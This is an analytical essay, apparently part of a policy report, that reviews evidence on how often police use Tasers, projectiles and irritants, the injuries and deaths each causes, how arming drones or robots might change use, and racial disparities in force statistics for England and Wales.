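*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial with the City of London Police, the small force that covers London's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, the researchers randomly picked 400 frontline shifts to include an officer carrying a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts that had none. Officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the shifts without them. Their colleagues on the same shifts, who had no Taser, used force 19% more often, and the rate across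 the whole police force was 23% higher.

Taser use accounted for hardly any of this increase. According to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel worked, officers drew a Taser nine times in the year and discharged it twice. The rest came from other kinds of force, which in this trial included handcuffing, restraint and CS spray. Counting only discharges would have missed nearly all of the policy's effect.

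The simple cost model doesn't predict this. We could extend it by supposing that a Taser makes other force less risky for officers, because an officer who grabs someone has a backup if the struggle goes badly. Ariel instead attributes the result to the weapons effect, in which suspects become aggressive first and officers respond. The trial didn't measure what officers or suspects were thinking or feeling, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

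The Police Federation of England and Wales' *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* objects that officers with Tasers get sent to more dangerous calls. The federation represents officers and wants all who qualify to be able to carry Tasers, but this is a fair point about the 48% figure. Random assignment made the shifts comparable, but a dispatcher could still have sent the Taser carrier to the most dangerous calls within a shift. The objection is much weaker for the 23% figure, because reassigning calls within a shift doesn't change the shift's total, so 23% is the better number to take from the trial.

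The claim that assaults on officers doubled is much shakier, because it rests on six assaults during Taser shifts and three during the others. If Tasers made no difference, each of the nine assaults was equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The chance of six or more landing on the Taser side is

(84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 512 = 130 / 512, or about 25%.

Here 512 is the number of ways nine coins can land, and the numbers on top count the ways to get six, seven, eight and nine heads. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the figure to 51%, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The data fit anything from fewer than half as many assaults on Taser shifts to about twelve times as many. The comparison is uninformative because assaults are so rare, although the university's account says the researchers consider the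 doubling significant for that same reason.

The same test applies to a result that favors Tasers. The public made five complaints about Taser shifts and nine about the others, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 42% of the time.

### Would the officer really have fired a gun?

The most encouraging evidence on shootings comes from a training exercise. Sousa and colleagues (2010) put 64 officers through staged confrontations and randomly assigned half of them to carry Tasers in addition to their usual weapons. When the role-player posed a potentially lethal threat, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used their firearms, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers. Having a Taser made no difference when the role-player resisted only passively.

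These results strongly favor the Taser, with fewer shootings and no sign of added use. But as Ba and Grogger note, the sample was small and the setting artificial. Officers in an exercise know that an instructor is watching, and they don't face the fatigue of arguing with someone at the end of a ten-hour shift. The exercise is better evidence that officers can substitute a Taser for a gun than that they usually do.

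Shootings are so rare that most field studies can't test whether Tasers affect firearm use. Ba and Grogger describe a comparison of departments with and without Tasers that found no significant effect, but it apparently included only about 100 firearm incidents. A study of the Washington State Patrol had only 13 in three years. The same study found that total use-of-force incidents rose 74%, from 269 in 2005, before the patrol adopted Tasers, to 469 in 2007, after it did. But there was no comparison group, and crime or reporting habits could have changed too. Force incidents also rose sharply in Orlando, Florida, after police adopted Tasers. They fell in Austin, Texas, though it was unclear whether police there were counting incidents or officers.

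Officers often say that a Taser saved someone's life. *Technological Innovation and Police Officers’ Understanding and Use of Force* (Sierra-Arévalo, 2019) is based on about 1,020 hours spent with officers in three large American city departments and 108 recorded interviews. One officer described a man with schizophrenia who was pulling a dark object from his waistband. The officer had his finger on the trigger when his partner fired a Taser, and the object turned out to be a wallet.

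Another of Sierra-Arévalo's cases shows why such accounts can mislead. Before his department issued Tasers to everyone, an officer faced an 18-year-old who held a knife a few feet away and demanded to be shot. The officer badly wanted a Taser and thought he would have to fire his gun. Then the young man's sister arrived and talked to him, and he put the knife down. If the officer had carried a Taser, he would probably have used it and sincerely counted it as a shooting avoided. An officer's belief about what would have happened is evidence, but it will tend to overstate how often a Taser replaces a gun.

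*The Norwegian police's use of conducted energy weapons*, Norway's evaluation of its own Taser trial by Hansson, Inzunza and Stjerna Doohan, makes a more modest version of the same claim. Officers said they had been able to resolve such situations before they had Tasers, but could now do so with less intrusive force and a lower risk of injury. On this account, Tasers mostly replace batons, pepper spray or riskier tactics, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than saving a life.

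A Taser also has to work before it can replace a gun. APM Reports' *When Tasers Fail* (2019), an investigation by American public radio journalists, found 258 cases over three years in which a Taser failed to subdue someone whom police then shot dead. Officers in some big cities rated Tasers as unreliable up to 40% of the time. Many of those 258 people might have been shot anyway, but Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023), in *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, argue that in numerous cases the presence of a Taser led officers to shoot when they otherwise would not have. For example, an officer who steps closer to get within Taser range may have no time left if the darts miss.

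*Can police use of less-than-lethal weapons reduce harm ...?* (Sheppard and Welsh, 2022) systematically reviews the research but focuses on encounters that are already violent. A forecast of how often a weapon will be used also has to cover encounters that would otherwise have stayed peaceful, because that is where added use happens.

### Convenience and the fear of punishment

Effort and sanction, two of the factors in the model, seem to matter a great deal in practice. Alpert and colleagues found that in agencies that issued Tasers, officers used them four to five times as often as pepper spray. Most agencies allowed both weapons against the same level of resistance, so the rules don't explain the gap, but convenience may. Pepper spray can blow back into an officer's face, and someone has to decontaminate the suspect afterwards. After using a Taser, the officer mainly has to remove the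 darts.

Sierra-Arévalo's interviews show how this works among new recruits. In one department, three inexperienced officers followed a distressed man into a convenience store and ordered him to put his hands behind his back. He refused. One officer fired a Taser at him three times as he cried and tried to hide behind cardboard displays, but the darts stuck in his coat and had no effect. A second officer fired a Taser and a third used pepper spray before they restrained him by hand. A sergeant who considered this excessive force recalled asking one of the officers why he hadn't just grabbed the man. The officer answered that it "would've put me more at risk".

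Officers in these departments saw the Taser as a weapon that keeps everyone safe, and Sierra-Arévalo argues that this belief contributes to its overuse. This is some of the limited evidence that how people think of a less-lethal weapon, and not only whether they have one, affects how readily they use it. The evidence is only suggestive, because much of it consists of veterans' complaints about rookies, and such complaints presumably predate the Taser.

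He also describes a use of force that many records would omit because it leaves no dart, wound or spent cartridge. An officer points the Taser so that its red laser dot appears on someone's chest, and the person usually gives in. One officer said he had done this "tons of times". Another did it to a passenger who was fidgeting during a traffic stop, then handcuffed him and found no weapon. According to the Police Federation, 85% of British Taser incidents end this way, without a discharge. If that is roughly right, a forecast based on discharges would have to be multiplied by six or seven to cover all uses.

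The strongest evidence on sanctions comes from a court ruling. In *Armstrong v. Pinehurst* (2016), the federal appeals court for five states, from Maryland to South Carolina, held that police may not use a Taser on someone who resists but poses no immediate danger. The National Institute of Justice's *Conducted Energy Devices* (2019) gives figures compiled by Reuters for six cities in the region, where Taser use fell by between 47% and 95% that year. Officers had the same Tasers and presumably met much the same people, but the rule and the prospect of losing a lawsuit had changed.

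Boehme, Martin and Kaminski (2022), in *Evaluating the 4th Circuit’s decision to limit officer use of Tasers*, found that injuries among suspects fell significantly after the ruling. If most of the Taser uses that stopped had been substitutes for something harsher, suspects should have fared worse. However, the study also found that officers threatened people with firearms more often, which suggests the ruling had a drawback.

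Restricting less-lethal weapons may lead to more deaths. UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024) summarizes research by Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck on changes in US appeals court rulings. They found that when courts became stricter about Tasers, police shot and killed more people. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Chicago, where giving officers Tasers didn't detectably reduce shootings. The Chicago estimate may be too imprecise to show the benefit. Taking Tasers away may also have a different effect from never issuing them, because officers who have come to rely on them may be out of practice at the alternatives.

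### Rerunning the model for a machine

None of the studies above involved a remote operator or an autonomous machine, so they measured the model's costs only for officers at the scene. They can still suggest whether each cost will increase or decrease use of the weapon.

In Chicago, officers got hurt less often in Taser incidents than in hands-on ones, and a drone operator would face almost no risk of injury. This makes the weapon less of a burden to use and should increase its use. But safety also makes waiting easier, since an operator who isn't in danger can keep talking through a loudspeaker. In the made-up example, cutting the weapon's burden against a mild resister from 4 to 2 produced an added use because the burden of talking was 3. If talking from a safe distance has a burden of only 1, the operator goes back to talking. The effect on use depends on whether distance lowers the burden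 of force by more than it lowers the burden of patience, and none of these studies tested that.

How often the weapon is used will depend partly on how long the machine can wait. A robot parked in a hallway can wait for hours, but a drone with a low battery and other calls to answer can't. A department could reduce any added use by having a second drone ready to take over.

Each use also takes less effort, because the operator doesn't have to chase anyone, get dirty or report a torn uniform. The gap between Tasers and pepper spray suggests that officers respond strongly to convenience, and it is the closest thing here to a measurement of that effect. But both weapons are handheld, so the size of the effect for a drone is a guess.

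A drone also can't take someone by the arm, so its operator's only option between talking and using the weapon is to call an officer. An officer without a Taser would have grabbed the moderate resister in the example, but the drone's operator has to use the weapon or wait for an officer to arrive. This increases weapon use wherever officers are far away, which is one reason to send drones alongside officers rather than in place of them.

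The model also assumes that an officer cares to some extent about harm to the suspect. One expert quoted after the Dallas killing thought that distance makes force easier to use. If so, concern for the suspect also restrains a remote operator less. Close-up video could have the opposite effect on some operators, and these police studies don't separate the effect of distance from that of other factors.

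A drone operator could face a higher or lower chance of punishment than an officer on the scene. A drone records what it does, and a supervisor can watch live, so an operator may feel more at risk of punishment than an officer working alone. But recordings deter only if someone reviews them, and Chicago's oversight agency chose to investigate only some Taser incidents. It may also be unclear whether the operator, the commander who approved the flight or the company that wrote the software is responsible. Since Taser use fell so far after *Armstrong* and after Chicago's retraining, punishment is probably the deterrent that a police chief can control most.

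How often the weapon is used depends as much on the number of encounters as on the chance of force in each one, and drones can reach many encounters. Chula Vista's unarmed drones answered roughly 3,000 calls a year. Suppose an armed program of that size handled 15 calls a year in which officers would have used force anyway, and the drone's weapon replaced that force every time. If operators also used the weapon in 1% of the remaining calls, they would add about 30 uses, twice the number of substitutions. These rates are invented, but they show that even very restrained operators can add more uses of force than they replace when they see many people who pose no threat.

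The number of machines a department buys may matter for the same reason. *Taser Devices* (Podratsky, 2022), an undergraduate thesis on 18 large American departments, found that issuing Tasers to a select group of officers was associated with 38% fewer injuries to officers from unarmed assaults. The reduction disappeared when departments issued them to all patrol officers. The thesis doesn't measure how often officers used force, and departments may have expanded their programs for reasons that also affected injuries. But the pattern would make sense if officers bring Tasers mainly to the calls that need them when there are only a few, and also use them on other calls when every officer carries one. This is a reason to start with one or two armed machines that officers must request, rather than arming every drone that answers a call.

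Most of these deterrents still apply when a human has to approve the machine's use of force, but the effort shrinks to pressing a button when the software presents a target. The operator also decides whether to refuse a suggestion instead of having to think of using force. That probably increases use, especially if the software flags many people.

For an autonomous machine, someone weighs the drawbacks of using force once, when setting the conditions under which it fires, rather than at each encounter. After that, the number of uses depends on how many people meet those conditions or appear to. Suppose the hypothetical patrol robot that sprays irritant at intruders in a closed area passes 200 cleaners, guards and late workers a night and mistakes one in a thousand for an intruder. It will spray people who have every right to be there about 73 times a year. Retraining the operators wouldn't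 help, because these errors don't come from an operator choosing the weapon out of laziness. To reduce them, the owner would have to change the threshold for firing or put a person back in charge of each discharge.

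## Estimating injuries and deaths

How serious 73 mistaken sprayings a year would be depends on the harm per use, meaning the chance and severity of injury each time someone uses the weapon. Researchers usually estimate this from police reports, by calculating the share of people injured when officers used a weapon on them. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 field studies, most of them American, and found injury rates for Tasers from 0% to 75.6%.

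Some of that spread may come from what each police force counts as a use. Suppose a Taser injures 20% of the people it shocks. If officers draw or aim it without shocking anyone in 85% of incidents, as the Police Federation says of Britain, and the force counts those incidents too, the injury rate falls to 3% although the weapon is no safer. Nielsen and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a study included those incidents.

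### Injury rates by weapon

*Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller but more uniform set of records, covering 2,348 incidents at 17 large American agencies between 2015 and 2019. Unlike most earlier studies, it also separates injuries that put someone in the hospital from milder ones. In the table, the figures for any injury are averages from Nielsen and colleagues, and those for hospitalization or death come from Petersen and colleagues.

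| Type of force | Any injury, all studies | Any injury, better studies only | Hospitalization or death, raw | Hospitalization or death, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Taser | 24.5% | 26.8% | 11% | 13% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% | 24% (all impact weapons) | 16% (all impact weapons) |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% | 50% | 37% |
| Hands, fists and feet | 59.4% | 31.4% | Not studied | Not studied |

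For each weapon, the adjusted column estimates what would have happened if officers had used it in every incident, with the same people and circumstances. The adjustment matters because officers don't choose weapons at random. It can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how hard someone was fighting.

Pepper spray ranks safest and dogs most dangerous on nearly every measure, although the 95.7% figure for dogs comes from a single study. The comparison between Tasers and bare hands matters most for substitution, but it is much less clear. Across all the studies, hands injure people more than twice as often as Tasers, while in the better studies the gap is under five percentage points. Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence weak.

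### The dispute over Tasers and dart wounds

The best-known result in the Taser's favor comes from *The effect of less-lethal weapons on injuries in police use-of-force events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009), which analyzed 24,380 cases from 12 police departments. After accounting for other factors, it found that the odds of injury to a suspect were 65% lower when officers used a Taser and 69% lower when they used pepper spray. A 65% cut in the odds is smaller than a 65% cut in the risk. If half of suspects would otherwise get hurt, the odds are 1 to 1. Cutting them by 65% leaves 0.35 to 1, so the risk falls from 50% to about 26%.

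Results differed a lot between departments. The National Institute of Justice brief, by several of the same researchers, reports that the odds of suspect injury were almost 90% lower in Miami-Dade and 48% lower in Seattle when officers used a Taser, but it found no effect in Richland County, South Carolina.

Another study in Nielsen and colleagues' review compared seven agencies that adopted Tasers with six matched agencies that did not. The agencies with Tasers did better on six of nine safety measures, including severe injuries to suspects. The two groups did not differ in suspect deaths, but 13 agencies probably have too few deaths to reveal a difference.

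Terrill and Paoline (2012), in *Conducted Energy Devices (CEDs) and Citizen Injuries*, reached the opposite conclusion. They coded two years of force reports from eight mid-sized agencies and found that when officers used a Taser, people were more likely to get hurt and their injuries were more severe. In Nielsen and colleagues' table, the risk of injury from a Taser is 1.65 times that of physical force and about three times that of pepper spray, but well below that of impact weapons.

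Much of this disagreement is about whether to count the two small punctures that Taser darts normally make when they hit skin. MacDonald and colleagues did not count them as injuries, whereas Terrill and Paoline objected to leaving out a wound merely because the weapon is supposed to cause it. If darts pierce the skin of 100 people and 30 of them also suffer bruises, cuts or something worse, the injury rate is 30% when punctures are excluded and 100% when they are included.

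*Quantum of Force* (2015), a reply to Terrill and Paoline, uses police data to show that counting punctures significantly raises the number of recorded injuries. It argues against counting them because researchers don't routinely count the equivalent minor effects of other kinds of force.

That argument is persuasive for comparing one weapon with another, but it is weaker when officers use a Taser on someone they would otherwise have talked to. That person has two wounds instead of none, and calling the result "no injury" hides the harm. A department should therefore record punctures separately, excluding them when it compares a Taser with a baton and including them when it compares a Taser with conversation.

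Punctures may not explain all of Terrill and Paoline's result, because their severity scale went up to broken bones. The scale also treated transport to a hospital as a sign of severity, which would overstate some injuries if some agencies sent people there just to have darts removed.

Officers' injuries depend on what happens after they fire a Taser. *Police Use of Force and Officer Injuries* (Paoline, Terrill and Ingram, 2012) found that officers were generally safer when they used only a Taser, but in some cases less safe when they combined it with other force. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance gives officer injury rates of 5% with a Taser alone, 9.6% without a Taser and 14.2% with a Taser and physical force. If a drone fires the Taser, its operator is out of reach, but the officers who come to handcuff the person can still be injured.

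### Deaths after Taser shocks

More than 200 Americans had died after Taser shocks by 2011, according to the National Institute of Justice brief. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) cites a Reuters count of 163 deaths, mostly in the United States, in which an autopsy named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. Neither figure comes with a count of how many people officers shocked, so neither gives a death rate.

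Three people died in the 2,348 incidents that Petersen and colleagues studied, two after police used a Taser and one after police used a dog. That is roughly one death per 800 uses of a less-lethal weapon, but with so few deaths, the data are consistent with rates from one in 3,800 to one in 270. The researchers drew their sample from the fifth of agencies with the most police shootings, where encounters may be unusually dangerous.

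Even the worst of those rates is far below the risk from a gunshot. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* that American police killed more than 1,200 people in 2024 and that firearms caused 97% of the deaths. Tasers, physical force, police vehicles and everything else caused the remaining 36 or so. A Taser is very likely to save a life when it is actually used in place of a gun.

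People disagree about whether Taser shocks kill people or whether those who died would have died anyway. Many of the dead had taken drugs, had heart disease or had just been in a long struggle. An expert panel convened by the National Institute of Justice found no clear medical evidence of a high risk of death or serious injury from a Taser's direct effects. Police officials typically argue that most of these people would also have died in a hands-on arrest. Alpert and colleagues, who wrote the institute's brief, proposed testing this by comparing deaths in custody that involved a Taser with similar deaths that did not.

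Field studies haven't settled whether Taser shocks contribute to deaths. In one study reviewed by Nielsen and colleagues, two people collapsed and died 5 and 20 minutes after a shock, and the medical examiner concluded that the Taser had not contributed. In another, Lee and colleagues found that sudden deaths in custody rose to 6.4 times their earlier rate in the first year after agencies adopted Tasers. However, sudden deaths are rare, and Nielsen and colleagues rated the study as low quality.

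Laboratory experiments are more reassuring but less relevant. Baliatsas and colleagues reviewed 33 of them and found no consistent link between shocks and serious health problems. But 27 of the experiments used law enforcement officers as volunteers, 19 had fewer than 30 participants, and 30 kept the shock to 15 seconds or less. Experimenters often attached metal clips instead of firing darts. Small samples are also likely to miss rare harms. Even if a shock killed one person in ten, an experiment with 30 volunteers would have a 4% chance of recording no deaths.

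The volunteers were also much healthier than the people police meet. Baliatsas and colleagues summarize guidance from Axon, the manufacturer, as suggesting that a brief shock is safe for healthy adults who are not pregnant, elderly, under the influence of drugs or living with a psychiatric disorder. In the Seattle data in the National Institute of Justice brief, 76% of the people on whom officers used force were impaired by alcohol, drugs or mental illness, so they would fall outside that group.

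Axon paid for at least part of 17 of the 33 experiments. *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* describes studies that Axon sponsored at its sales events, where police officers often received beer or a free Taser for taking part, and notes that no regulator formally oversees tests of such weapons. Azadani and colleagues had earlier argued that company-funded research was more likely to find Tasers safe. Baliatsas and colleagues saw no obvious difference in results in their own set, but the company's studies tended to be smaller. Small studies are less likely to detect a rare harm, so this could bias the literature even if everyone reports their results accurately. One of Axon's experiments did find that a prototype had taken over a volunteer's heart rhythm, and that version was never approved for public use.

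Researchers agree more about which shocks are dangerous. Deaths often involve several Tasers or many cycles from one. In pig experiments, standard shocks of 5 to 15 seconds did not cause ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heartbeat that stops the blood from circulating. Two 40-second shocks caused it in some pigs, and three pigs died after long exposures. Alpert and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of three standard five-second cycles, and reassessing the person's resistance after each. Falls are the other clear danger. By 2011, at least six people had died of head injuries after a shock made them fall.

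### Kinetic projectiles

The largest reviews of projectiles look at people who were already injured. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) covers 26 studies of 1,984 people injured by rubber bullets, plastic bullets, beanbags and similar rounds. Of these people, 53 (3%) died and 300 (15%) were permanently disabled.

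These percentages overstate the danger to someone who gets hit, because medical journals rarely report cases where the only injury was a bruise. One of the 26 studies covered 17 people, all of whom died, and another covered 154 people, all of whom had permanent disabilities. Together they account for about a third of the deaths and half of the disabilities in the review. Both studied rubber-coated metal bullets in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so their results are a poor guide to the danger of a sponge round from an American launcher. The review's three American studies cover 242 injured people, of whom four (1.7%) died.

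Fewer studies report how often each use of a weapon causes injury or death. Petersen and colleagues found that 24% of incidents with impact weapons ended in hospitalization or death, but their category mixes projectiles with batons and flashlights. In one American study that Nielsen and colleagues tabulate, munitions such as beanbags and pepperballs were about nine times as likely as other force to injure the person, though officers may save these weapons for more dangerous people.

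In Haar and colleagues' review of projectile injuries and deaths, 84% of eye injuries caused permanent blindness, while fewer than 1% of injuries to the arms and legs caused permanent disability. Strikes to the head or neck caused about half of the deaths.

Rounds can be dangerous at both short and long range. A round fired up close can break the skin and damage organs, and eight of the studies linked severe injuries to firing from too near. Rounds are inaccurate at a distance because makers give them a broad surface, which slows them down but also makes their flight unpredictable. Some rounds missed their targets and hit bystanders.

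Lowering a projectile's energy doesn't fully prevent serious injuries. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* (Fierz, 2024) counts 36 known eye injuries from rubber pellets since 1980. Regulators had assumed that the pellets had too little energy to penetrate an eye, but a blow can destroy sight without penetrating the eye.

Physicians for Human Rights' *Lethal in Disguise 2* updates the count with medical literature from 2016 to 2021. It lists 2,190 injured people, including 12 who died and 945 with permanent disabilities. Metal birdshot, a hunting ammunition, caused 82% of the injuries, so these totals are also of little use for estimating the harm from a single rubber or sponge round. Physicians for Human Rights campaigns for limits on these weapons, and Haar's projectile review was part of the same effort. Readers who discount Axon's studies because of their funding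 have a similar reason for caution here, although a review is easier to check when it lists the studies it used.

Evidence from recent American protests is limited. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*, a 2026 engineering paper, cites reports of dozens of chest injuries from police projectiles in Los Angeles in 2025. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) records 14 patients with projectile injuries at one trauma center in 48 hours during the city's 2020 protests. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from either count without knowing how many rounds police fired. In Iran, *From Mechanisms to Meaningful Recovery*, a 2026 review of brain injury care, describes a rise in young patients with pellet wounds to the head and eyes, some of whom had trouble getting treatment.

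### Irritants

The chemicals in irritants rarely kill people. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reports 5,131 people with documented injuries across 31 studies. Of these, 58 were permanently disabled and two died. One of the two was a man in Bahrain who stopped breathing after someone fired tear gas inside his home. The other died of a head injury from the munition that carried the gas.

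In the review, 6% of the injuries from pepper spray were severe, compared with 28% of those from CS. These percentages aren't a reliable measure of how dangerous the two chemicals are relative to each other, because the cases came from different sources. About 70% of the injured people come from the records of one American poison control system, which cover pepper spray and presumably include many mild cases. The CS studies include more people from protests and enclosed spaces.

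Tear gas canisters often do more harm than the gas inside them. Physicians for Human Rights counted at least 14 deaths in the later literature, all caused by the impact of a canister. Drones that drop tear gas also create a risk of impact injuries. Ignoring air resistance, a canister that falls 30 meters hits the ground, or a person, at about 24 meters per second (54 miles per hour). A department that approves a drone to drop tear gas is therefore also approving the use of a kinetic projectile.

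The jet from even a handheld irritant device can penetrate the body at very short range. *Fatal, self-inflicted injury caused by a pepper spray gun* (Hajdu, Leyrer and Reiter, 2025) describes a man who bled to death after the jet tore an artery in his pelvis.

Gas is more dangerous in confined spaces because the dose depends on both concentration and length of exposure. Someone who can walk away from a cloud breathes much less of it than someone locked in a cell or hiding in a closet. Heat and humidity can worsen skin injuries, and children, older people and people with chronic illness are more vulnerable. Panic can kill more people than the gas does. Haar and colleagues' review of irritants left out stampedes, but it mentions reports of four in Africa that killed a total of at least 89 people after police or others used irritants on crowds.

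### Multiplying harm by use

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by harm per use. A weapon that halves harm per use therefore raises total harm if the number of uses more than doubles. All the inputs in this example are invented:

| Situation | Uses of force a year | Share of people injured | People injured a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers use only their hands | 100 | 40% | 40 |
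| The new weapon replaces hands every time | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| The new weapon also brings 150 added uses | 250 | 20% | 50 |

If the weapon only replaces other kinds of force, it prevents 20 injuries a year. When the added uses are included, however, 50 people are injured a year, 10 more than before, and 30 of them are people on whom nobody would otherwise have used force.

The break-even point is easy to work out. If S is the number of substitutions, the weapon can bring this many added uses before total injuries rise:

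S × (old harm per use ÷ new harm per use − 1)

In this example, the limit is 100 × (40 ÷ 20 − 1), or 100 added uses. If the new weapon injured 30% of people instead of 20%, the limit would be only 33. The better Taser studies suggest that Tasers are only slightly safer than hands, which would allow very few added uses.

A weapon that increases injuries can still reduce deaths. Suppose the same weapon also replaces one police shooting a year, that half of the people police shoot die, and that the weapon kills one in every 1,000 people it is used on. The shooting would have caused an average of 0.5 deaths a year, while the weapon's 251 uses cause about 0.25, so deaths fall by half. At about 500 uses a year, the benefit would disappear. If the weapon never replaces a shooting, the 0.25 deaths are all additional.

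Added uses may be milder than substitutions, because the people involved aren't fighting. If only 10% of added uses lead to injury, the 150 added uses cause 15 injuries, and the total is 35, slightly below the original 40. But the department's annual report would show that the weapon's injury rate had fallen from 20% to 14%. The rate would have fallen because officers were also using the weapon on people who weren't fighting, though it would look like the result of better training. A falling injury rate is therefore good news only if the number of uses isn't rising. Nielsen and colleagues raise a similar concern about studies in which looser Taser policies appear to reduce harm.

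In real cities, this calculation does not always show an increase in harm. Force incidents rose sharply in Orlando after police adopted Tasers, but the National Institute of Justice brief reports that average monthly injuries to suspects fell by more than half. If that figure counts all injuries, total harm fell despite the extra force. However, the brief also calls the figure an injury rate, and the analysis probably left out dart punctures, as MacDonald and colleagues' work did. In Chicago, total injuries to suspects did not change significantly.

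### What a machine changes

All of these injury rates come from people using weapons at the scene, and a machine could raise or lower each of them.

A steady mount and good tracking software might put more rounds into thighs and fewer into faces, which would prevent many of the worst injuries. A ground robot is well placed to aim this way, but a drone fires from above, where a person's head and shoulders are closest to it and hide much of the rest of the body. Aiming from a drone is also harder because the wind moves it while the target runs. A manufacturer's hit rate is weak evidence of safety unless the manufacturer also reports where on the body the rounds hit.

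A machine can control firing distance better than an officer can. Officers misjudge range in a struggle, but a robot can carry a rangefinder, and its software can block any shot that is too close or too far. That helps only if the weapon is both safe and accurate at some range, and Physicians for Human Rights doubts that any such range exists for projectiles used at protests.

A drone's camera may show a roof edge or a busy road that an officer on the ground would miss, and using a Taser near either can cause a fatal fall. But a camera can't detect the smell of gasoline, which a Taser's spark can ignite. Pregnancy, frailty and illness may also be harder to notice on camera. Before releasing gas, the operator needs to know who else is in the building, which an aerial view won't show.

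**Ability to stop.** No one can call back a projectile or a cloud of gas, but a Taser can stop after five seconds. Remote use creates pressure to continue, however, because the person may get up before anyone arrives. *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* (Kunz, Ho and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Tasers on drones may need longer shocks for this reason. The researchers gave 14 volunteers at an Axon training course shocks of about 20 to 30 seconds from the company's newest model, and found no burns or other electrical injury to the skin. The volunteers, who each received $500 and a Taser, could end the shock after 20 seconds, and half of them did so before 30 seconds. Because the researchers placed the darts by hand and studied skin wounds, the results provide no evidence about falls and very little about the heart.

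A 30-second shock is twice the limit that Alpert and colleagues recommend. If the nearest officer is two minutes away, keeping someone down until then would take 24 standard cycles, or eight times the limit. A safe system would therefore need a cap on total shock time that the operator can't override, and it would have to shut off the current if the radio link failed. Before firing again, an autonomous machine would also need to distinguish a person who is still resisting from one who is convulsing or unconscious.

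**First aid.** An officer who has used a less-lethal weapon on someone can check for a pulse, start chest compressions or drag the person out of gas. A drone can do none of this, and its operator can only call for help. Seven of the studies in Haar's projectile review linked delays in medical care to worse outcomes. Sudden cardiac arrest must be treated within minutes, so the same shock is more dangerous from a drone that arrives ten minutes before anyone else than from an officer standing beside the person. A department could remove most of that extra risk by forbidding the operator to fire until someone trained in first aid is close enough to reach the person at once, but the drone would then lose much of its speed advantage.

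## Finding out against whom it will be used

The same Taser shock is probably riskier for some people than for others, so harm per use depends partly on who is shocked. Whether the same groups keep being shocked also matters for fairness. Since 2017, police in England and Wales have had to record details of the person they used force on in every use-of-force report, so their figures are unusually complete.

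### England and Wales, year to March 2025

The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) counts 812,449 reports in the year to March 2025. The next edition, *Police use of force statistics, April 2025 to March 2026*, was due in October or November 2026 and may change some of the ratios below.

Each report covers one officer's use of force on one person, so two officers who restrain the same man file two reports. The Home Office estimates that the number of people is about 73% of the number of reports, though only 39% of reports were good enough to use in the estimate. Half of the recorded tactics were handcuffing, and in two thirds of those cases the person complied, so "all force" in these statistics is mostly mild. The statistics also leave out designated public order events, so they are little help with crowds.

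Officers filed 33,421 reports of Taser use, of which 2,557 involved a discharge. In nearly all the others, they drew the Taser, aimed it, put its red dot on someone or sparked it as a warning. About one use in thirteen was therefore a discharge, roughly half the share that the Police Federation's figure implied. About a fifth of the discharges involved more than one firing, and a tenth lasted longer than the standard five seconds.

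The table compares how often Black and white people experience each kind of force, relative to their numbers in the 2021 census. A ratio of 3 means that reports involving Black people are three times as common per resident.

| Black-to-white ratio | England and Wales | Without London's Metropolitan Police | Metropolitan Police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All force | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| All Taser uses | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
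| Taser drawn or aimed, not discharged | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Taser discharged | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

StopWatch, a British group that campaigns on stop and search, compares a ratio of 4.5 for Tasers with one of about 3.5 for all force. Both figures are correct for the Metropolitan Police, but the official ratio for all force in England and Wales is 3.0.

The national ratio of 3.0 is lower than the ratio either in London or outside it. London's police record less force per resident than police elsewhere, and about half of Black residents live there, compared with a much smaller share of white residents. Combining the areas therefore lowers the Black rate more than the white one, so the separate ratios are a better guide. Outside London, the disparity for Tasers is 21% higher than the disparity for all force, and in London it is 29% higher, whereas the national figures suggest 50%. Most of the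 Taser disparity is already present in the disparity for all force.

### What a population rate measures

The Taser ratio can be split into two parts:

Taser uses per resident = force reports per resident × Taser uses per force report

Outside London, the Black-to-white ratio is about 3.4 for the first part and 1.2 for the second, for a combined ratio of 4.1. The first part could be split again, into how often police meet someone and how often those meetings end in force, but nobody records the ethnicity of everyone the police meet.

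Researchers sometimes compare the use of force with another police activity, such as stop and search, rather than with the population. Black people make up 4% of the population, 13% of stop-and-search incidents and 12% of use-of-force reports, where police recorded ethnicity. They are heavily over-represented in the use of force compared with the population, but not compared with searches.

The second comparison can hide bias, because a search is a police decision. Suppose officers search 100 white people and 300 Black people from groups of equal size, and use force in 10% of the searches of each group. If 200 of the searches of Black people had no good basis, neither did the 20 uses of force that followed. The population comparison can exaggerate bias, because it counts the effects of differences in crime, poverty and police deployment as differences in how officers behave.

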